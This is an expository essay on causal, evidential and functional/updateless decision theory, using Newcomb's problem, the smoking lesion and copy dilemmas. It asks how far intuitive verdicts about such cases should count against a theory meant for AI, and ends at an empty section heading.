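# When a disturbing implication should count as evidence against a decision theory meant for AI

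## Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

Decision theory studies which option is rational for an agent with given beliefs and preferences. Nearly everyone in the field accepts some version of the rule that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. But since 1969 philosophers have disagreed about what this rule means when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two established positions. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and its close relative functional decision theory (FDT) are more recent and come largely from people thinking about how an artificial agent should choose.

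In much of the debate over these theories, someone describes a situation, works out what a theory recommends there, and finds the recommendation absurd or dangerous. This might show that the theory is false, or only that nobody should build a machine that follows it. To tell which, we need to know what the theories recommend and how they arrive at it.

### Expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns a utility of 1 to passing without fun, −8 to failing without fun, 5 to passing after a fun evening and −2 to failing after one. Studying gives her a 90% chance of passing,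 and not studying a 20% chance. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

One option dominates another if it is better whatever the state of the world, but choosing the dominant option can be a mistake when the state depends on the act. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases a fun evening is better than a dull one, so she should not study. Her argument fails because studying affects whether she passes, so the probabilities of passing and failing have to vary with whether she studies.

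The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss has no influence on the second. An agent's act can likewise be evidence about something she cares about without influencing it. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether she should count such evidence when she decides what to do.

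### Two readings of "if"

EDT counts it. Its formula weights each outcome by ordinary conditional probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and P(outcome | act) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. The act with the highest total is the one whose performance would be the best news.

CDT counts only what the act brings about:

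EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory*, one draws a diagram of what causes what, sets the act to the value under consideration, and recalculates the probabilities of only the things causally downstream of it. The philosopher David Lewis reached much the same result by averaging over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts, and giving those hypotheses probabilities that do not change with the act.

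*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes evidential and causal decision theory as using different kinds of "if". With the evidential "if", the agent updates her whole picture of the world on the assumption that she acts in a certain way. With the causal "if", she holds fixed everything her act can't influence and works out what the act would cause. Both theories use the agent's own probabilities. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) builds this into its definitions, since an agent's model of the world may be wrong. For most everyday choices the two theories assign an act the same value, because an act usually correlates only with what it causes, but in the famous cases they assign different values.

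### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best known of these cases in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box after predicting one-boxing, or left it empty after predicting two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

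A follower of EDT notes that one-boxing would be strong evidence of a full box, and compares:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one box. A follower of CDT starts from some probability p that the box is already full. Since the choice cannot affect the contents, p is the same for both options:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
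- Two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box for every value of p, so CDT recommends taking both. This is another dominance argument, but it avoids the student's mistake, at least if causal dependence is the kind that matters. Schwarz's chapter adds an argument about a friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants the agent to end up with as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, and so seems to have no reason not to follow it.

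One-boxers find it just as obvious that they are right. Nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand, and the agent can choose which group to join. (Whether the first group's wealth says anything about its rationality is a long dispute in itself.)

The conflict arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is R, EDT recommends taking one box whenever R × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, that is, whenever R is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a defence of CDT, emphasises this low threshold because such a predictor is far more ordinary than one who is nearly always right. Neal also states a condition that informal versions of the problem tend to omit, that nothing the agent privately knows should already tell her what the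 predictor guessed. Suppose the predictor asked the agent only whether she studies philosophy, and she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. Then she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem was meant to make people doubt EDT, as Newcomb's problem makes many people doubt CDT. Schwarz's chapter recounts that tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted the idea that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a genetic disposition causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. The problem supposes that this is true. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer 99% of the time, people without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent does not know whether she has the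 lesion. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and everyone without it abstains. On the evidential formula, abstaining is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends abstaining. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. But abstaining protects nobody, because it does not change whether the agent has the lesion. CDT therefore recommends smoking, which leaves the agent $1,000 better off either way. Lewis objected that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of "managing the news".

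The smoking lesion case is a weaker refutation of EDT than it looks. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the desire itself is evidence of the lesion. An agent who notices her craving already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it, so EDT permits her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares, who themselves reject EDT, recommend that philosophers drop the example, because nobody in a population that followed EDT would smoke, and smoking would therefore not be correlated with the lesion. The case is still useful as the clearest example of a correlation that most people think a rational agent should ignore.

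### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. In one version, the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same deterministic program on the same inputs, and the agent cares only about her own money.

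EDT recommends cooperating, because the agent receives $1,000,000 given that she cooperates, since her copy then certainly does too, and only $1,000 given that she defects. CDT recommends defecting, because for any probability q that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more. Lewis observed that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy in the predictor's place.

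Many people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem hesitate to defect against an exact copy of themselves. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing case against CDT. If the agent writes a sentence on the whiteboard in her room, the same sentence appears on the whiteboard in her copy's room, and she cannot make the two boards differ. Likewise, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. CDT's calculation still depends on those impossible outcomes, because it holds the copy's act fixed while varying the agent's.

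Causal decision theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that cooperating is only a good sign. The agent has no contact with her copy, so she gets more by defecting whatever the copy does, and a good decision aims at good outcomes rather than at signs of them. The two sides agree on all the facts but disagree about whether a rational agent may evaluate her options by imagining a combination of acts that she knows to be impossible.

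CDT and EDT also disagree when the players are only imperfectly alike. In Schwarz's version, the agent is 80% confident that her partner will do whatever she does. If both confess, they each serve five years in prison, and if both stay silent, they each serve one. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves eight years. Conditional on her own choice, the agent expects to serve 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if she confesses. EDT therefore recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing, as it would against a stranger.

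### Functional and updateless decision theory

Some people want to one-box and to cooperate with their copies, but also to smoke. Neither of the older theories, applied in the plain way, recommends all three, and FDT is an attempt at a rule that does. Yudkowsky and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, propose that an agent choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision algorithm everywhere it runs.

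They explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees one display 7336 can be confident about the other, because both are computing the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence", and they put it where CDT has causal dependence:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | do(my algorithm outputs act)) × U(outcome)

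An exact copy runs the agent's algorithm, so in the copy dilemma the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and FDT recommends cooperating. A good predictor has a working model of that algorithm, so in Newcomb's problem she compares $990,000 with $11,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same numbers for a different reason, and the difference shows in the lesion problem. A lesion does not compute anything, so supposing that her algorithm gave another output does not change her chance of cancer, and she smokes.

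Yudkowsky and Soares offer a test of whether FDT has a principled reason to treat a predictor differently from a lesion or merely picks the popular answer each time. A follower of CDT can run this test. If offered a binding commitment to one-box before the predictor guesses, she will accept, because the commitment will cause the predictor to fill the box, but she will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because it will do nothing for her health. The two cases therefore differ even by causal standards.

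| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstain (unless the craving already gives the news) | smoke | smoke |
| Dilemma against an exact copy | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

UDT is the older of the two newer theories. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the position of an AI that has access to its own source code and must decide what output to give. In its developed form UDT evaluates policies, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe:

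EU(policy) = Σ P(outcome | my algorithm implements policy) × U(outcome)

Here P is the prior, meaning the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. As McAllister (2011) describes it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent scores every possible policy without using any input, keeps the best one, and only then looks up that policy's output for the input it has received. According to a discussion under the post *UDT1.01*, Dai's first version chose an output for the input at hand, and choosing whole policies was a later correction.

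One of Dai's examples shows what it means not to update. An AI holds $100 when someone tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the AI is asked to hand over the $100. If it lands tails, the AI receives $10,000, but only if a predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. Assume that the predictor is always right. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $100. Then the coin lands heads. The AI can no longer receive the $10,000, so both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $100. UDT recommends handing it over, because the policy of paying on heads had the higher expected value before the toss.

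Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate two ideas in UDT. The first is to select policies instead of single acts. The second is to judge each policy by its logical consequences as well as its causal ones, so that all instances of the algorithm change together. FDT is built on the second idea, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that they would prefer it to select policies too. The two theories therefore agree in most cases, and an objection to one usually applies to the other.

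### An unfinished part of the theory

Both FDT and UDT depend on asking what would happen if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. For a deterministic algorithm and a fixed input, a different output is logically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. To use the FDT formula, an agent needs to know what else would be different in that impossible situation, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no general method for working this out. They assume the agent already has a diagram of the relevant dependencies, and they describe constructing one from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

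Soares and Fallenstein describe some of the relationships such a diagram would have to capture. An opponent may run the agent's algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Another may do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A third may have only a rough idea of how the agent thinks. For each opponent, the diagram would have to show how much of the opponent's behaviour the agent should imagine changing along with her own.

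An alternative is to let the agent work out by formal proof what follows from each of its possible acts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use a trivial choice to show how this can fail. A program may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what it would get in each case, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It would then take the $5, so the claim that it takes the $10 would be false. In standard logic a false claim implies anything, including that the program gets $0, so a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. With enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes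 the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open in 2019. Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if some conjecture were false, even when its falsity may be impossible, and people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. These abilities give some reason to expect progress, but they don't supply a definition. The older theories also have gaps. The evidential formula is undefined for any act the agent is certain not to perform, and the causal formula needs a causal diagram that it doesn't supply. FDT's gap is wider, though, and it affects how to read objections to the theory. FDT gives a clear verdict when a case stipulates an exact copy or a faithful model of the agent, but when the resemblance is loose, a critic who reports what FDT recommends has usually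 had to fill in part of the theory.

### Copies and predictors of programs

Neal disputes the common view that nobody will ever face Newcomb's problem, even as a claim about human beings. A predictor who sorted people into categories and knew how often each category takes one box could plausibly beat the 50.05% threshold with present-day methods. But Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is beyond current technology.

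Software largely removes that obstacle. Anyone who has a deterministic program and knows its inputs can run it to see what it does. They can also run it a thousand times, in which case it may well have to deal with its own copies. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, which is enough to make CDT and EDT disagree. An outsider who obtained the source code would be in a similar position.

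Prediction by simulation also complicates the causal verdict. If the predictor runs a faithful simulation of the agent, and the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, its choice may be what causes the predictor to fill the box. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends one box after all. So we cannot always infer what a CDT-following machine would do from the textbook version of a case, because its choice also depends on how the prediction works and what the machine believes about it.

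Causal decision theory and functional decision theory (FDT) can both recommend actions that seem terrible. Many causal decision theorists hold that it is rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself, even if this means collecting $1,000 when mutual cooperation would have paid $1 million. In the much-discussed Bomb case, FDT recommends taking a box that the agent can see contains a bomb. Someone who finds one of these recommendations intolerable could reject the theory, keep the theory but refuse to build it into a machine, or decide that their reaction is mistaken.

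## How a judgement about a case can count against a theory

To reject a decision theory because of something it recommends, a critic needs a short argument. If X is the recommended act, it runs:

1. If the theory is true, X is the rational choice in this case.
2. X is not the rational choice in this case.
3. So the theory is false.

The two premises entail the conclusion. But a defender can accept the first premise, insist that the theory is true, and conclude that X is rational. For example, a critic and a defender of CDT can agree that it recommends defecting against an exact copy of oneself, and disagree only about whether defecting is irrational. That is the second premise, so the critic's argument is as strong as the support for it.

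Disputes about FDT have often stalled at this point. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog treat one kind of recommendation FDT makes as a decisive objection to it, while writers on the forum LessWrong insist that the recommendation makes sense.

A defender can sometimes deny the first premise instead, that the theory recommends X, as Eells did when he argued that EDT permits smoking in the lesion problem. But often both sides agree about what the theory recommends, and the critic has to explain why we should trust the judgement that X is wrong.

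Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, points out that the critic assumes, without saying so, that judging imaginary cases is a good way to learn the truth about their subject. Copernicus's opponents also relied on an unstated assumption. They argued that if the Earth went round the Sun, the stars would appear to shift over the year, and since nobody saw them shift, Copernicus was wrong. This assumed that the stars were close enough for the naked eye to detect the shift, so the opponents could properly conclude only that either Copernicus or this assumption was mistaken. Likewise, a critic who finds a theory's implication absurd may conclude only that either the theory is false or the sense of absurdity is a poor guide. Galileo had to persuade people that the telescope was trustworthy before Jupiter's moons could count against the older astronomy, and Mizrahi thinks philosophers should likewise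 show that the judgements behind their counterexamples are trustworthy.

The philosopher Saul Kripke considered the intuitiveness of a claim "very heavy evidence" for it and doubted that anything could be more conclusive. Mizrahi replies that even the best available method may be a bad one. That is true, but it doesn't much help someone defending a decision theory. People accept the principles behind causal and evidential decision theory largely because those principles seem right to them, so a general distrust of what seems right would weaken the case for a theory as well as the case against it. The defender needs a reason to distrust judgements about cases more than judgements about principles.

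Sjölander complains that decision theorists give their verdicts without formal grounds. The causal theorist James Joyce wrote of Newcomb's problem, "I'm convinced that causal decision theory has it right here", while Levinstein and Soares asserted that EDT gets it right and CDT gets it wrong. Sjölander wants decision theorists to state an explicit measure of how well a theory performs. The complaint is partly fair, but causal theorists do offer informal grounds, such as the advice that a friend who could see inside the boxes would give. Someone also still has to judge which measure captures rational choice, a difficulty DiGiovanni and Clifton emphasize in "Winning isn't enough".

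### Reflective equilibrium

Most philosophers who argue from cases treat every verdict as open to revision. Whether or not they name it, they use a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart explain in *Reflective equilibrium* (2025), one starts with initial commitments on a subject, tries to systematise them in a theory, and adjusts both the commitments and the theory until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

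Rawls wanted to start from "considered judgements", which are those a person makes when reasonably well informed, not upset or frightened, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. They can concern a single case or be quite general.

Suppose someone judges that it is rational to one-box, to cooperate with an exact copy, and to smoke in the lesion problem, but is also attracted to EDT, which implies that smoking is irrational. She may give up EDT, perhaps for a replacement such as FDT, or keep it and accept that smoking is irrational. To reach what Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories on subjects such as causation and free will.

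On this view, a verdict about a case counts against a theory that contradicts it, but other considerations can outweigh the verdict. Rawls described even our firm convictions as "provisional fixed points".

However, making opinions fit together does not make them true. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think a person's initial confidence in a judgement matches its credibility. If it doesn't, the method may produce only beliefs that are coherent but false. Baumberger and Brun, who defend a version of the method, therefore require enough of the resulting commitments to have some credibility independent of coherence.

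To prevent circular support, the philosopher Norman Daniels added the rule that a background theory must draw on judgements other than the ones it is meant to support. Some supporters of FDT, for example, say that an agent should think of herself as a decision algorithm, so that what her copy does is in a sense her own action. If they believe this only because it leads her to cooperate with her copy, they can't cite it as a further reason to cooperate.

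### Verdicts and reasons

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that reflective equilibrium, as most people understand it, gives verdicts a role they can't fill. The essay opens with an exaggerated example in which a clever friend has played a new dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but it seemed "super intuitive" to play. The friend concludes that it makes sense to assign a higher probability to winning, which gives the game a positive expected value. This is the wrong way round, because the odds should settle whether to play. DiGiovanni thinks people make the same mistake when they feel sure that they should cooperate with a copy of themselves and then adopt whichever theory implies this.

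DiGiovanni argues that to judge that one should choose A is to claim that one has decisive reasons to choose A, where a reason is a consideration about the situation that makes an act worth choosing. Any justification for that claim must come from those reasons, so the feeling that A is right, however strong, adds no support of its own.

The next premise is that a reason can be convincing even if no deeper reason supports it. DiGiovanni's example is "If A would certainly cause better consequences than B, you should prefer A". Someone can accept this without claiming that a deeper reason exists. A reason may also concern only one case, so the contrast is not between general principles and particular cases. "My copy is logically bound to cooperate if and only if I do" is a reason because it identifies something about cooperating that might make it worth choosing.

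Verdicts still help people find reasons. DiGiovanni shares the common verdict that one should smoke in the lesion problem, and traces it to the idea that deciding is not about managing the news. DiGiovanni also feels strongly that one should cooperate with a copy, seemingly because the two choices are logically linked. But acting on that link also looks like managing the news. Together, the verdicts raise the question of whether a logical link can justify a choice in a way that a mere correlation cannot. If it can't, and the independent case for EDT is strong enough, DiGiovanni would consider accepting news management.

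The same method applies to a case called Pascal's mugging. A stranger, who has proved beyond doubt that he tells the truth, asks for $5,000 that would otherwise go to the Against Malaria Foundation. In return he will roll a die with a trillion sides, and if it shows a seven he will turn the accessible universe into a utopia. If the donation would save one life, paying has the higher expected value whenever

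(1 / 1,000,000,000,000) × U(utopia) > U(one life saved)

that is, whenever the utopia is worth more than a trillion times as much as the life. Nearly everyone feels that one shouldn't pay. One could secure that answer by putting an upper limit on utility, but DiGiovanni objects to doing so for that purpose. A utility function is supposed to represent how much the agent values things, so the question is whether she really thinks a utopia is worth less than a trillion lives. If she does, she has a reason to refuse.

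Some philosophers knowingly argue in the direction that DiGiovanni rejects. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that we have no idea whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good in the long run than giving to the Make-a-Wish Foundation. He then wrote that he was inclined to reject this conclusion and infer that one of his premises was false, though he couldn't immediately say which. DiGiovanni also feels that the malaria charity is better but asks what supports that feeling. One possible answer is that its total expected consequences are better, but Mogensen's argument makes this hard to believe. Another is that we may set aside the consequences we know nothing about and compare the rest. This is a substantive claim about how to choose, and we can examine it without mentioning either charity.

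Rawls wanted principles that explain and extend our judgements as well as accommodate them. If a theory only had to match our verdicts, it would not need to explain anything. One reader of *VDT: a solution to decision theory*, a humorous LessWrong post, asked what good our elaborate theories are if asking the language model Claude fits our intuitions better. This objection is stronger against judging theories only by how well they match our verdicts than against wide reflective equilibrium, which also requires explanation.

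### Intuitions as predictors and as expressions

DiGiovanni allows that a verdict might also serve as a sign of good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni's companion essay, *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, distinguishes this use of intuitions from another.

An intuition is a predictor when someone treats it as evidence of something else. A chess grandmaster's feeling that a position favours White is better evidence than a beginner's, which isn't good evidence, because the grandmaster has analysed many positions and learned from wins and losses. An intuition is an expression when someone uses it only to report how convincing they find a claim. If a person says that a contradiction couldn't be true, it would be strange to object that she has no experience of worlds with a different logic. DiGiovanni thinks it is a category error to ask how reliable an intuition used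 this way is.

If someone treats a verdict as a predictor, though, it is fair to ask how accurate such predictions have been. DiGiovanni argues that we have had plenty of practice at finding the easy reasons behind our verdicts, such as the one about managing the news, but much less with reasons that take years to put into words. Once people have thought hard about a case, those are the reasons a verdict would have to predict. DiGiovanni can't think of many examples of such reasons, and hasn't seen anyone defend a verdict by citing a record of successful predictions. Well-designed studies could change DiGiovanni's mind.

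### Replies on behalf of verdicts

The philosopher Michael Huemer gives considerable weight to verdicts, and one defence of doing so compares intuition with sight. If I seem to see a table, I am justified in believing it is there unless I have grounds for doubt, and I don't first need an argument that my eyes are reliable. If it seems to me that I should cooperate with my copy, perhaps I am justified in believing that too. DiGiovanni accepts the point about tables but replies that a verdict, unlike a perception of a table, is a claim to have reasons.

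This answer shows less than DiGiovanni needs. A nurse may be justified in thinking that a patient is getting worse before anyone has found the infection responsible. Her impression is evidence of the illness, though it doesn't cause it. A verdict could likewise be evidence that decisive reasons exist without being one of them. DiGiovanni can reply that we trust the nurse's impression as a predictor because she has seen many patients and learned what happened to them. The comparison with sight therefore still depends on whether such verdicts are reliable.

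Verdicts that persist despite every argument against them also call for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares intuition with perception using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after one has measured them. Similarly, such a verdict may rest on a good reason that nobody has identified yet, or it may be mistaken.

DiGiovanni's claim that only verdicts face the question of reliability has a more serious difficulty. It works best for people who think that intuitions about reasons express attitudes. Normative realists believe that there are facts about what is rational, whatever anyone thinks. For them, as DiGiovanni concedes in a footnote, saying how convincing one finds a claim also means making a prediction about the normative truth. A realist can therefore ask how reliable our sense is that managing the news is irrational, and nobody has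 a track record for that either. Realists could still accept that verdicts need reasons behind them, but they would have to worry about the reliability of both kinds of intuition.

One commenter on the two essays argued that when we decide whether to call something "knowledge" in an imaginary case, we are checking what we mean by the word, not predicting anything. If this also holds for "rational", verdicts about cases are direct evidence about the concept that a decision theory tries to describe. DiGiovanni answered that norms involve more than meanings. Someone who understands the word "bad" but doubts that suffering is bad is making a different kind of mistake from someone who doubts that bachelors are unmarried, which is a mistake about language.

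Another reader supported DiGiovanni, writing that since people's intuitions differ, letting verdicts justify theories seems to imply that there are no objective facts about rational choice, and a method shouldn't assume that. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's answer to this kind of objection is that when two people reach different equilibria, each can look for the point where they diverged and ask who made the better judgement there, so disagreement alone does not show that there is no fact to find.

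Others argue that people who have spent decades on decision problems might have a trained sense for them, as grandmasters do for chess, even if they can't explain it. The LessWrong post *When Intuitions Are Useful* includes the objection that we can't calibrate intuitions, because wherever we have an independent standard we don't need them. A reader asked why we couldn't calibrate them where we have such a standard and then rely on them where we don't. For decision theory this would mean testing people on ordinary bets and investments. But CDT, EDT and FDT nearly always agree about those, so a person could do very well on the test and still have no special insight into Newcomb's problem. *The "unreliability" of epistemic intuitions* stresses the difference between being right more often than wrong and being trustworthy.

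We can also test verdicts for consistency, which requires no outside standard. Clarke does this with judgements about causes in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*. In one story, Jo eats a mint that contains both a stimulant and its antidote, and falls asleep at midnight. In another, Anna takes a black pill, which can send her to sleep, and an amber pill, which stops the black one from working but sends her to sleep itself. In an informal survey, Clarke found that people typically deny that the mint caused Jo to fall asleep but agree that the amber pill caused Anna to. Clarke then describes a single evening in which the mint and the amber pill are the same tablet, and both stories are true but incomplete accounts of what happened. Adding detail to a true story shouldn't reverse the facts about what caused what, so at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. CDT doesn't depend on these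 judgements, because it needs only the effects that each available act would have. But the example shows that people can be confident about simple cases and still be mistaken about one of them.

It is also hard to be sure that a reason's appeal is independent of the verdicts it supports. Lewis's complaint about "managing the news" sounds convincing to someone who has just imagined giving up a harmless pleasure because of a lesion, but less convincing when she imagines defecting against her copy. If a reason's appeal varies with the verdict, anyone who tries to judge the reason on its own merits may be relying on the verdict without noticing.

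DiGiovanni answers a related objection, that reasons need further reasons, by having the casino friend give a better explanation. The game costs $1 and pays $3 if a fair die comes up even, so its expected value is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The friend can afford to lose, values each extra dollar about equally, and sees no reason to think any side of the die is more likely than another. This explanation doesn't depend on already feeling that one should play, but it does depend on an agreed way to calculate expected value, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate it.

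DiGiovanni lists several arguments about that disagreement that don't start from verdicts. Carlsmith asks why, if physics fixes both the past and the future, it should be any stranger to think of oneself as making a difference to the past than to the future. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that an agent who deliberates in front of Newcomb's boxes may be discovering a commitment she has had all along. That commitment would have influenced the prediction, so CDT itself would recommend one box. These arguments may be wrong, but a person with no feelings about Newcomb's problem could assess them.

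However, DiGiovanni's method arguably undermines most "money pump" arguments, which many decision theorists would be reluctant to give up. These are arguments that an agent's preferences are defective because they would lead her through a series of trades to a certain loss. DiGiovanni objects that such arguments show a problem with a pattern of choices without explaining what is wrong with the preferences themselves.

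DiGiovanni and the defenders of reflective equilibrium can be close in practice. Scanlon holds that the method must not exclude any class of considered judgements from the start, but someone using it could be persuaded by DiGiovanni's argument to give verdicts less weight. Once people have traced a verdict to a reason, both sides will want to examine that reason. They differ over a verdict that people still find compelling after every reason anyone can give for it has failed.

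### How far a verdict should lower confidence

Probability theory can make that disagreement more precise. Suppose someone is undecided about a theory and gives it a probability of 0.5. She learns that it recommends X and, after careful thought, X still seems wrong to her. She estimates that X would seem wrong to her with probability 0.3 if the theory were true and 0.6 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is:

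P(theory | X seems wrong) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 1/3

So the verdict is evidence against the theory but doesn't refute it. How far her confidence in the theory falls depends on the ratio between the two estimates. If they were 0.1 and 0.9, it would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If both were 0.6, it would stay at 0.5 however strongly she felt, because she would be just as likely to have that feeling if the theory were true as if it were false. DiGiovanni's doubt about track records amounts to doubting that anyone knows these two numbers are far apart.

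Her final probability also depends on how confident she was to begin with. If she had given the theory a probability of 0.9, the same reaction would have lowered it only to about 0.82. Someone who finds an objection strong but keeps the theory may therefore be responding correctly to the evidence, provided she had good grounds for her earlier confidence.

The calculation also shows when a verdict adds no evidence beyond the reason behind it. Suppose smoking seems right to her in the lesion problem only because she thinks deciding isn't about managing the news, and she has already lowered her confidence in EDT for that reason. Given that she thinks this, she would have reacted the same way whether EDT was true or false. The ratio is then 1, and lowering her confidence again would count the same consideration twice.

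A theory can also be false in several ways. Suppose she gives FDT a probability of 0.5 and EDT and CDT 0.25 each, and one-boxing seems wrong to her. FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing, so she estimates the chance of this reaction at 0.3 if either is true, and at 0.9 if CDT is true. The average over FDT's two rivals is 0.6, as before, and FDT again falls to one third. EDT falls to one sixth, and CDT rises to one half. FDT is still twice as probable as EDT, because an objection to something both theories recommend gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

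### Cases that rest on the same assumption

Climenhaga (2018), in *Intuitions are Used as Evidence in Philosophy*, observes that philosophers reject a theory more confidently when they have several counterexamples from diverse cases, and takes this as a sign that they treat intuitions as evidence. This pattern doesn't show that they are right to do so, but if intuitions about cases are evidence, it makes sense to give more weight to counterexamples from diverse cases.

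Take someone who gives CDT a probability of 0.5. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem seems wrong to her, and so does defecting against an exact copy. Suppose that each reaction has a probability of 0.3 if CDT is true and 0.6 if it is false. If the two reactions are independent once we settle whether CDT is true, her probability should fall to:

(0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.225 = 0.2

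But her two reactions probably aren't independent, because the cases are so similar. If both rest on the assumption that a rational agent should take account of what her choice reveals about another agent's, a mistake in that assumption would undermine both. Suppose there is an 80% chance that her second reaction just repeats the first and a 20% chance that it is a fresh judgement. After the first reaction, the probability of the second is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if CDT is true and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if it is false. These are nearly equal, so the second case lowers her probability for CDT only from 0.33 to about 0.32.

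The 80% figure is made up. It may be too high for people who take both boxes but hesitate to defect against a copy, since for them the copy dilemma must involve something that Newcomb's problem does not. A critic can estimate the overlap by asking whether she would keep her second verdict if someone talked her out of the first. All these figures also assume that she didn't pick the cases to make CDT look bad. A critic who lists five stories about accurate predictors, and would give up all five verdicts if she gave up one, has little more evidence than she had after the first story.

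## Who shares these judgements, and why people differ

Critics who reject a theory for its verdict on Newcomb's problem are disagreeing with many informed people. In 2020 the philosophy website PhilPapers surveyed 1,785 philosophers. Of these, 714 skipped the question about Newcomb's problem or said they did not know it well enough. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of the other 1,071 accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% taking both. The rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

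### Polls of philosophers and other readers

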